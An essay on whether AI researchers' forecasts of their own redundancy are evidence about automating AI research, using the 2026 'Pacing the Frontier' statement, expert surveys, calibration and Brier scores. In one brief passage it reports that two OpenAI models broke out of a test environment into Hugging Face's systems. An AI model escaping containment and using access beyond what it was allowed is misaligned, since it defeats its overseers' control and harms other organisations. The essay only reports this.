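# Whether AI researchers' predictions of their own redundancy are evidence about future automation

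## What AI researchers say about their own replacement, and what would make it evidence

Many AI researchers now say that AI systems will soon do the researchers' work of designing, building and testing AI systems. This is called automation of AI research, whether machines take over the work in part or in full. Some researchers go further and make an own-redundancy prediction, which says that AI will do most or all of their own work by some date. The predictions that attract the most attention come from insiders, people who do technical work at a company building the most capable AI models or who recently did. Insiders work with systems that the public has not seen. People choosing a degree or drafting a labor policy don't have that access, and have to decide how much an insider's prediction should change their own estimate of what machines will be able to do.

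### Two statements from the summer of 2026

Jerry Tworek spent seven years at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, where he worked on its coding and reasoning models and became a vice president of research. He left in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. In August he gave an interview to MTS, a streaming news show, which led to a headline that human researchers have two years left.

Tworek's own claim was weaker. When the host asked how much longer people would have to stay in the research loop, he first answered that there was still some time. In the Chinese translation of the interview that accompanies 许's article, *前OpenAI研究副总裁：人类研究员的时间还剩2年，整个AI研究迅速走向自动化*, he then roughly estimates that human researchers will keep an important role in AI discovery for *at least* two more years. This is a minimum, and someone who expects human researchers to matter until 2040 could say the same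 thing. In the introduction, 许 presents the minimum as a deadline ("only the last two years") and also credits Tworek, in paraphrase, with a firmer forecast that the whole cycle from idea to tested result will run automatically in two years, and that people will matter to it about as much as they now matter to top-level chess. Anyone who read only the headline would be reacting to the firmer claim.

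In the rest of his answer, he said researchers keep telling one another that these are their last few days of work, so they had better get things done now and rest afterwards. But he also said that AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) have mostly poor research ideas, and that no model yet understands the subject as deeply as a person who has spent ten years on it. Agents are good at carrying out clear instructions. If they cut an experiment from a month to a day, it runs thirty times faster, but people at his company still decide which experiments are worth running. At an event that summer, Tworek gave a different account of the work left for humans. AGI House's *Jerry Tworek & Core Automation, Auto-research is moving from benchmarks* opens with the line "There is no way to outsource your understanding" and reports his view that agents will produce more ideas than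 people can inspect, so checking will become the bottleneck.

Tworek has a stake in automating AI research. His company, Core Automation, wants to be "the most automated AI lab in the world", according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. Axios (2026) reported in the month of the interview that it was seeking up to $500 million. The show also has a stake, because the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs it, according to Gizmodo's *New a16z-Backed News Brand Wants to Be Like Cramming Every X Post* (2026).

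A month earlier, on July 28, 2026, a much larger group of employees from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. They write that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", that the resulting acceleration is hard to predict, and that it might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing such development. A copy of the list saved on the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A day later the count had passed 1,200, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the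 chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, published an objection the same day, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026).

The statement is a weak forecast. The signatories report what companies believe, soften it with "could", and give neither a year nor a definition of "automating". Without a date, it is not strictly a prediction of their own redundancy. Someone could sign it in good conscience whether they put the chance of full automation within five years at 10% or 90%. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reproduces OpenAI's endorsement, which is no more definite and says the need to slow down may come "at some point in the future". The post itself supports the letter because the future is uncertain, the world will need the ability to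 steer in many possible futures, and the groundwork takes time. That argument does not depend on automation being near.

One signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has elsewhere described a plan to have a full "AI Researcher" by March 2028, a system of many agents that can work on hard problems independently. Even then, he says in The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist trusts AI with experiments*, "you still want people in charge and setting the goals". His date for the system therefore doesn't tell us when researchers will become redundant. Surveys that ask researchers when AI research will be automated have the same wording problem.

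### "They know best" and "they are selling something"

Readers tend to be quick to either trust or distrust such statements. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, leaned toward trust. He told Nolan that the companies are bitter rivals, so strong agreement among their staff "is a warning that we really ought to pay attention to".

Insiders do see some things first. A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. One was an unreleased research system that only OpenAI's own staff could have worked with at that point.

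But understanding AI well doesn't mean knowing when it will take over a job, and researchers disagree enough about the timing that it is hard to rely on their expertise. In 2024, the research group Epoch AI interviewed AI researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Two participants expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions within five years, which could automate half or more of their work, based on how they said they spent their time. Others expected much less. Some researchers reject the framing altogether. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the speaker urges colleagues to set boundaries on what they hand over, and not to "simply roll over and accept" that AI will do much of their work.

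Suspicious reactions are just as easy to find. A guest in The Diary Of A CEO's *AI Whistleblower* said of predictions by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman that "they profit enormously off of this myth". Critics of the July statement suspected that established firms were seeking rules that suit them (regulatory capture). The AI Daily Brief listed other complaints, including virtue signaling and naivety about China.

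This objection also has some merit, because a founder raising money for an automated laboratory gains when investors believe that laboratories can be automated. But the founder may sincerely believe it too, and would be raising the same money if it were true. David Krueger, who has worked in AI research for longer than OpenAI or Anthropic has existed, made a similar point to Canadian members of parliament about the warning that AI could cause human extinction. In the record at openparliament.ca, he calls the theory that this warning is a corporate publicity stunt "demonstrably false", because the concern is decades old, but grants that executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote a product.

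Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will do most AI research by some given year, and then hears Tworek's prediction. Trusting or distrusting Tworek is not enough to determine whether that estimate should rise to 21%, 40% or 80%.

### Four tools for weighing a prediction

People learn from testimony by taking somebody's word for something. A neighbor might say that the bakery is closed today. If she has just walked past it, what she says depends on whether it is closed, so her testimony is good evidence. If she is only assuming so because it is Monday, her testimony is evidence of her assumption. If the listener is already standing in front of the locked door, her testimony adds nothing, however reliable she is.

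Researchers' statements, too, are the strongest evidence when they reflect something the listener cannot see, such as how an unreleased model performs in daily use. They are much weaker evidence when the researchers are reasoning from public facts. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its Claude models were writing the large majority of the code that went into its codebase. A reader who has already taken that into account should not count it again because an Anthropic employee had it in mind when signing a letter in July.

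The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Take a mechanic who tells a driver that the car needs new brakes. Suppose this mechanic says so to 90% of the customers whose brakes are worn and also, being fond of the extra income, to 30% of those whose brakes are fine. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. To apply it, the driver multiplies the odds they started with:

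new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A driver who thought there was a 20% chance of worn brakes had odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The mechanic's answer raises the odds to 0.75, a probability of 0.75 / 1.75, or about 43%. The driver has learned a good deal from the mechanic, even though the mechanic has an interest in the answer and sometimes gives a false one.

Now suppose a mechanic with no interest in the money honestly believes that every car over five years old needs new brakes, and tells every owner so. The probability of hearing the warning is the same whether the brakes are worn or not, so the ratio is 1 and the probability that they are worn stays at 20%. The mechanic's sincerity doesn't make the warning informative, because a statement is evidence only if the speaker would have said something else had the facts been different.

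Tworek's two-year estimate is evidence only to the extent that the founder of an automation company would be more likely to give it if it were right than if it were badly wrong. If those probabilities were 80% and 60%, figures chosen only for illustration, the ratio would be 1.33, and a starting estimate of 20% would rise to 25%. I would be careful about treating his remark that agents have poor ideas as an admission, which would deserve more weight because people seldom volunteer facts that hurt them. Core Automation's pitch is that today's model designs are the bottleneck and that it will build better ones, so a low opinion of current models helps the company.

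People with very different expectations could sign the July statement, so a signature does little to show whether automation is two or fifteen years away. It is better evidence that many insiders take the possibility seriously. The Hugging Face break-in also makes the number of signatures harder to interpret, because people are more likely to sign after a frightening week, however far off automation is.

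Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the predicted events happen. A weather forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about seven in ten of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. Checking this takes a record of many forecasts, because one wet or dry day cannot show it.

Several comments under the July statement describe being surprised by the pace of AI progress. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, writes in *Pacing the Frontier* that the speed of progress has surprised her "again and again", however often she updates her predictions. Matthew Rahtz, also at Google, calls the recent pace a shock even after three years spent evaluating what AI can do. A well-calibrated forecaster should sometimes be surprised by slow progress and sometimes by fast progress. If progress always turns out faster than expected, the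 forecasts have been too slow, which is some reason to take short dates more seriously. It is a weak reason, because these are recollections from people who chose to sign and comment, and there is no list of their earlier forecasts to check them against. Someone surprised by general progress also may not have misjudged the date of their own redundancy.

Good calibration can be cheap. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The Brier score catches this, because it also rewards telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

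Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A friend who is 90% sure that the train will be on time scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it is, and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it is late. Somebody who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25 every time. A single score of 0.81 does not prove that the friend is a bad forecaster, since even a well-calibrated person is wrong on one in ten of their 90% forecasts. Over many 90% forecasts, a well-calibrated person averages 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

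Squaring the error discourages exaggeration, provided that someone scores the forecasts. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster believes and *q* the probability the forecaster states in public. The expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*². Its slope with respect to *q* is 2(*q* − *p*), which is zero only where *q* equals *p*, so forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by saying what they believe. A founder who privately thinks 60% and announces 90% can expect a score of 0.33, against 0.24 for announcing 60%.

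Nobody can score statements like the two above. Tworek gave a rough length of time with "at least" in front of it and no probability, and the July signatories gave no date. To be scored, a prediction needs an event that outsiders can recognize, a deadline and a probability.

A careful reader therefore has to begin by establishing what a researcher is predicting. The next step is to check how accurate AI researchers' forecasts have been in general, and then how accurate insiders have been when they made predictions with dates attached about their own work. The reader then has to ask whether researchers can tell how much AI already does for them, and correct for their motives and for who gets asked. After that, the reader can compare insiders with other forecasters, consider how much the automation of AI research would imply for other jobs, and combine the findings into a probability.

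## Establishing exactly what is being predicted

A researcher who expects to be redundant in three years could have any of five things in mind:

- AI will do most of the researcher's tasks.
- AI will be able to do the researcher's whole job.
- The employer will stop needing the researcher.
- AI research will run without people.
- Machines will be able to do all work.

None of these claims guarantees the next, though each sounds like a bolder version of the one before it. Suppose a researcher, Ana, works 50 hours a week at an AI company. She spends 35 hours writing and fixing code, ten reading results and five deciding what to try next. Then an AI agent takes over the code. AI now does 70% of her work, measured in hours, but it cannot do her job because it chooses experiments badly. Her employer might value her more, since she can test her good ideas much sooner. Or her employer might find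 that three people with agents can do the work of five and let her go, although AI still cannot do everything she did.

Suppose agents later learn to choose experiments as well as Ana does. Machines could then do her whole job, but the company might keep her because it wants a person to be accountable for an expensive training run (the long computation that produces a model). If it did dismiss her, other people might still decide which models to release, so AI research would still need people. Even if AI research no longer needed anyone, laboratories would still need human electricians if machines could not yet wire a building.

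Some forecasters distinguish between AI completing a person's tasks and AI taking that person's job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a staff member estimates the probability that AI will complete specific tasks from the author's own work by specific dates, well enough that the author would want to use the result. One task is to rebuild the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters. The author adds that these forecasts are not a prediction of losing the job by early 2029.

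Some writers conflate predictions of different events. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The AI researcher that OpenAI plans for March 2028 would also work "under human supervision". *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) says that the leading companies expect to complete a handoff between 2027 and 2028, after which AI agents would develop their own successors with no human direction, execution, review or authorization. It cites OpenAI's post as one of its two sources for this claim, but OpenAI's date is for a supervised system.

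Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes something close to that more extreme event. It defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor, and adds, "We are not there yet".

### The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023

An advantage of surveys is that everyone answers a written definition. The best-known series began in 2016, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two rounds. In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers took part who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In October 2023 the number rose to 2,778 because the organizers invited authors from six conferences and journals. Both rounds invited researchers who had published, wherever they worked, so these are not polls of insiders. Most groups of researchers responded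 at similar rates, which is reassuring about the mix of people but cannot show whether those who expected early automation were keener to reply.

Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all human work in two ways. Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive, defined as when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated the date of full automation of labor (FAOL), when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Both groups were told to ignore cases where being human matters in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". Their answers are therefore not forecasts of unemployment, since an occupation could count as fully automatable while everyone in it still had a job.

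| Survey | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

These years come from an average of the respondents' forecasts, not from a typical researcher's answer. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The organizers fitted a smooth curve through each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. If half the respondents thought HLMI was 90% likely by 2047 and the other half thought it 10% likely, the average would be 50%, although nobody gave that probability. The actual answers varied widely.

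The gap between the columns is harder to explain. An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. The two dates should therefore be close together, but they were 69 years apart in 2023 and more than sixty years apart in all three surveys. The dates by which respondents gave a 10% chance were much closer, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

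Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the forecasts differ. The questions differed in other ways too. Only the HLMI group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so FAOL respondents who feared a war or a ban could allow for it in their dates. The FAOL group, 774 people in 2023, first had to date the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name one that would be among the last to go. Picturing a surgeon at work may make it harder to imagine that machines could do everything. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest two more possibilities in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the preprint of the 2023 results. Respondents may think that occupations include physical work but tasks do not, or they may have ignored the instruction and predicted when employers would actually switch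 to machines.

If people who had just read an explicit instruction to think about feasibility slipped into thinking about adoption, a researcher predicting their own redundancy off the cuff in an interview could easily do the same.

### Asking for a year or for a probability

The surveys also contained a cleaner experiment on wording. Half of the respondents received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half received numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. Somebody with a settled view would give matching answers either way. For example, someone who thinks there is an even chance of HLMI within 20 years would answer "20 years" for 50% on one form and "50%" for 20 years on the other.

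In the 2023 survey, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, in about 2040. Those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057. The organizers assigned the forms at random, so the difference comes from the form. In 2016 and 2022, the respondents who were given years also gave later dates. One plausible cause is that a form listing 50 years makes that seem like a normal distance to think about, while a form listing only probabilities leaves people to pick their own scale. Nobody knows which form gives more accurate dates, and the published estimate of 2047 gives them equal weight.

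Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the HLMI date moved 13 years closer. Changing the form of the question moved it by 17 years, and asking about occupations instead of tasks moved it by 69. So a difference of ten or fifteen years between two polls of researchers is weak evidence about AI unless the questions were the same. The 2022 and 2023 questions were nearly the same, and even the form that tends to produce later dates gave a shorter wait in 2023 (34 years) than the combined result in 2022 (37 years), so researchers' expectations had changed.

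Asking "How many years do you have left?" produces earlier predicted dates than asking how likely something is by a given year. The host asked Jerry Tworek the first kind of question, about how long people would stay in the research loop. The answer might have sounded much less urgent if the host had asked for the chance that human researchers would still matter in ten years.

### Where researchers placed their own work

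In 2023, AI researchers did not expect their own jobs to be among the first automated. When the FAOL group named an existing occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, more answers fell under "Computer and Mathematical" than under any other heading in the standard US list of occupations. Grace and colleagues counted 91 such answers, compared with 77 for the sciences, 56 for healthcare practitioners and technicians, and 49 for management. The lead is small, and 91 is less than an eighth of the 774 people in the group. The heading also covers mathematicians and all kinds of programmers, as well as AI researchers.

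The forecasts for single tasks are consistent with this. Respondents gave AI an even chance of replicating a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and of researching and writing one within 19. They gave machines an even chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new house within 17 years, slightly sooner than researching and writing a paper.

People may rank their own work as hard to automate because they know its difficulties, or because everyone's job seems special to the person doing it. Either way, the 2026 predictions go against that habit, which makes them more interesting than a boast would be. There were signs of this shift in the 2023 survey, whose respondents gave an earlier date for AI researchers than the 2016 respondents had, but later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and salespeople.

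These dates, including 2047 and 2116, are too old to cite as current expert opinion. The same respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but OpenAI's agents settled one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, in less than three. More recent polling has turned to other questions. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. We can't infer from this when they expect automation, since a researcher can want a slowdown because automation looks close or because it would be dangerous whenever it came.

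### The tasks inside the job

Surveys list "AI researcher" as a single occupation, but the job involves varied tasks. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities to describe their work. In their accounts, a researcher picks a problem, comes up with a hypothesis, designs an experiment, writes the code, gets it to run, studies the results and starts again.

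Six of the eight participants stressed how much depends on planning and on having the right hypothesis, but these seem to take up little of a project's time. Writing and debugging code takes far more, and remained a core part of the work even for senior people who manage teams. The participants also thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. AI could therefore do the work that fills most of a researcher's hours without taking over the planning and choice of hypothesis that determine whether the project is worth anything.

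All eight participants expected engineering to drive automation over the following five years, but they disagreed about how soon AI would be good enough at engineering. Two foresaw agents that would write the code and run the experiments, four expected helpful assistants that would fully automate little, and two expected only a modest effect on AI research. One participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper limit.

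They also disagreed about how much work a given ability would save them. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* describes a test task in which an AI system must replace one component of a supplied model with a leaner variant, retrain the model and measure how well it performs. One participant said that an AI able to do this would automate 60% of the participant's time. Another thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If such a system were built, the first might say that AI now did most of the job, while the second might hardly mention it.

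The participants also explained why doing a task is not enough to replace a person. If an agent tries a new method and reports that it failed, the researcher has to know whether the idea was bad or the agent made a mistake. If the researcher must redo the work to find out, the agent has saved them no work. Other obstacles they named were open-ended goals (such as raising a score from 75% to 80% by any means), reasoning over a large body of code, and methods that work only at a scale where nobody has tried them.

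AI has since improved at some of the planning as well. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. This is still a narrower skill than deciding which project to pursue.

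### How much of the work AI led in August 2026

Owen's interviews covered what researchers expected. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) provides a scale for describing what AI already does. It is named after O\*NET, a database economists use to look up the tasks that make up about 1,000 American occupations. The O\*NET entry closest to AI research is too vague to be useful here, with tasks such as analyzing problems "to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI listed more than sixty narrower tasks, such as watching a training run and catching faults as they appear, and rated each from 0 to 5.

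| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional look-ups, brainstorming or polishing | Work as they did before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive the work and review all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, starting from a general request | Supervise, correct and approve |
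| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

An employer could cut staff heavily at level 4, because one person may be able to supervise many agents. Research without people requires level 5 in every part of the work, including deciding what to build and release.

Anthropic has applied the scale to its own work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, it estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's further findings that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above and that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part Anthropic measured. So roughly two-thirds of the work, at least 64%, was at level 3, where AI does large pieces and people still make the decisions.

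These figures support the first of the five claims, since AI does a large part of most tasks at Anthropic. They don't show that it could do anybody's whole job, or how many people the company needs. Pistillo and colleagues read more into them, taking the 26% in their summary to mean that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. But at level 4 a person makes the request and approves the result, and later in the paper they say that consequential decisions of this kind remain under human control.

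The estimate is also less precise than a figure like 26% makes it look. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and Anthropic had its own models do the rating. Any such share also depends on how one counts. If AI leads five one-hour tasks and people lead five nine-hour tasks, AI leads half of the tasks but only 10% of the hours. An average can also understate AI's role. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI could be leading every task in one line of research, and so running it almost alone, while the company-wide share stayed low.

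It is tempting to extend the line from 1% to 26% and conclude that the share will reach 100% within two years. Companies probably hand over the easiest work first, though, and the last few percent matter more than their size suggests. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by this factor:

speedup = 1 / (1 − *s*)

At 26% automation, the speedup is about 1.35 times. At 90% it is 10 times, and it can't rise further until people hand over some of the remaining tenth. Until then researchers are indispensable, because all the other work waits for them. Anthropic has reported that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions idle, waiting for human input. That wait also gives a company a strong reason to remove people from the process as soon as it trusts the machines to manage without them. The 80% figure can therefore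 support both the view that researchers are indispensable and the prediction that they will soon be redundant.

### What a prediction has to specify

Besides giving a deadline and a probability, a prediction about AI research has to describe the event in some detail:

- **Scope:** some of one person's tasks, a whole job, a company's research or all work.
- **Feasibility or use:** whether machines could do the work, or an employer has actually let them.
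- **The human part:** what people still do, for instance whether they supervise and approve (level 4) or are absent (level 5).
- **The measure:** a share of hours or of tasks, and who does the rating.
- **Conditions:** what has to stay the same. Anthropic expects its own figures to shift if companies agree to slow down.

A researcher could meet all of these in one sentence: "Unless governments or companies impose a pause, there is a 40% chance that by the end of 2028 outside assessors will rate AI as autonomous in at least 95% of the working hours that go into Anthropic's research." Few people are this specific in interviews, so the listener usually has to fill in the missing details, and should start with the most modest reading that fits the words.

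## Checking how AI researchers' forecasts have turned out

People who distrust today's predictions often quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date the line to 1965, when Simon included it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and machines still could not do all human work decades later.

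The rest of the passage shows that Simon did not expect mass redundancy. He thought people would keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage over them, such as rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. But he was wrong about what machines could do. In 1957 he had also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after the deadline.

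In 1962, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines would be taking over the hardest problems in science by 1978, 16 years away. By 1970, after eight more years of research, he thought the goal was further off, and guessed that a machine far cleverer than any person would arrive in about 1994, 24 years away.

Some of the early optimistic forecasts may be invented. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of AI, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it. The article also gets Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and Muehlhauser gives other reasons to doubt it.

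### The 1972 poll

AI Impacts (2015), the research group behind the surveys described above, summarizes a 1972 poll with quite different results, taken among 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, published the results in 1973 with almost no account of the method. By Muehlhauser's reading, 27% expected machines to reach adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50.

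The first group's prediction was clearly too early. The second group's deadline passed in 2022, and few people would say that AI had reached the level of a human adult by then. The third and largest group was right that reaching that level would take more than fifty years. So the typical computer scientist in the poll was much more cautious than Simon.

Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, points out that there is little evidence that early AI forecasts were wildly optimistic. In *Michie and overoptimism* (2015), she counts 63 respondents in Michie's poll, but only 11 other predictions from before 1980 in the best-known collection. She adds that public statements tend to be more optimistic than surveys. The field's reputation therefore comes from about a dozen statements by people who chose to speak up.

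### The collection of 95 predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed a collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI, had compiled it by searching the literature. Of the 257 predictions, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the prediction gave a range and the median expert's answer if it reported a group's opinions. A poll of dozens of scientists therefore counted as one prediction, the same as an essay by one person.

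Armstrong and Sotala reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 predictions by non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. They also found little support for the popular theory that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

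In "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at dating human-level AI. They plausibly attributed this to a lack of feedback. People become good judges when they quickly find out whether they were right, as chess players do, but someone who predicts human-level AI for 2040 won't find out for decades.

But the comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column saying who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each person arrived at a date, in which one possible entry was "expert authority". Several people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, therefore counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. The journalist who wrote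 the *Life* article landed among the experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made an error, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them:

| Who made the prediction | Share 10 to 25 years ahead | Share more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general, human-level AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

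People trying to build human-level AI predicted that it would arrive soon twice as often as other AI researchers did, and four times as often as outsiders. Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse, but thought that every group except the outsiders still favored dates 10 to 25 years away.

The correction removes the evidence that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that the experts were right. The builders may have given near dates because they knew more, or may have become builders because they expected success soon. Insiders at today's AI companies most resemble this group, so the same doubt applies to them. The predictions also aren't all independent. About 70% of the individual forecasts in a collection that Muehlhauser examined came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, or people a single interviewer questioned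 in 2011 and 2012.

One argument in the 2012 paper does not depend on that spreadsheet. Armstrong and Sotala argued that steady work is fairly easy to schedule, but that nobody can say when a new insight will come. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859, and wrote that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved.

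### How the milestone forecasts turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast of human-level AI for 2047, but the surveys also asked about narrower achievements, and many of the dates predicted for those have passed. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, which asked researchers about 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. The respondents expected AI to reach 20 of them within ten years, by the middle of 2026.

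Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones in February 2023. He estimated that the researchers had expected about 9 to be met by then, and he judged that 10 had been, so the overall pace was close to what they expected. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. The score would have been about 0.27 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times closer.

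Levermore calls this a fairly good performance because shuffling the researchers' forecasts at random among the milestones gave a much worse score of 0.31. But shuffling produces confident forecasts about the wrong tasks, so its score is easy to beat. Someone who knew nothing about the individual tasks and gave each a 28% chance, the overall rate of 9 out of 32, would have scored 0.22. By this measure, the researchers' knowledge of which tasks were easier improved their score by almost nothing. However, Levermore's method was somewhat unfair to the researchers, since it rounded their probabilities down.

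The table below shows six milestones. "Too late" means AI reached the milestone before the date researchers predicted, and "too early" means that date passed before AI reached it.

| Milestone | Survey | Even chance by | Happened | Error of the forecast | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best players at new levels of Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not by February 2023 | At least 3 years too early | Disputed |
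| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | 2019 | 1 year too late | Disputed |
| Write simple Python code from a specification and examples | 2016 | 2024 | 2021 | 3 years too late | Clear |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns high grades | 2016 | 2026 | 2023 | 3 years too late | Disputed |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | 2025 | 25 years too late | Clear |
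| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2023 | 2050 | 2026 | 24 years too late | Clear |

Some of the cases are clear. OpenAI's Codex was writing short Python programs in 2021. In late 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students in which the best human score was 90. The open problem is the one about the Navier–Stokes equations.

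In poker, a program called Pluribus beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019, but it never entered the tournament. The essay milestone is disputed because Levermore counted it as unmet in February 2023, a few weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. In a later note in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he accepts that GPT-4's abilities seem to have been complete by then, but he kept the old score because his rules counted only what companies had made public. OpenAI's staff could have scored the milestone before he could.

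The Angry Birds forecast is disputed for another reason. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year *if it chose to*. A public success proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that nobody tried, and large AI companies have little to gain from a program that excels at Angry Birds. It is therefore harder to show that a forecast was too early than that it was too late.

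The size of the two mathematical errors also depends partly on when we check. We may already know that a 2016 forecast of 2050 was too late, but we can't show that it was too early until 2050 has passed. The same respondents predicted a machine-written bestseller in 2049, and that forecast can't appear in a table of errors yet. Levermore's count is a fairer test of whether forecasts tend to be too early or too late, because it included every milestone, whether or not AI had reached it.

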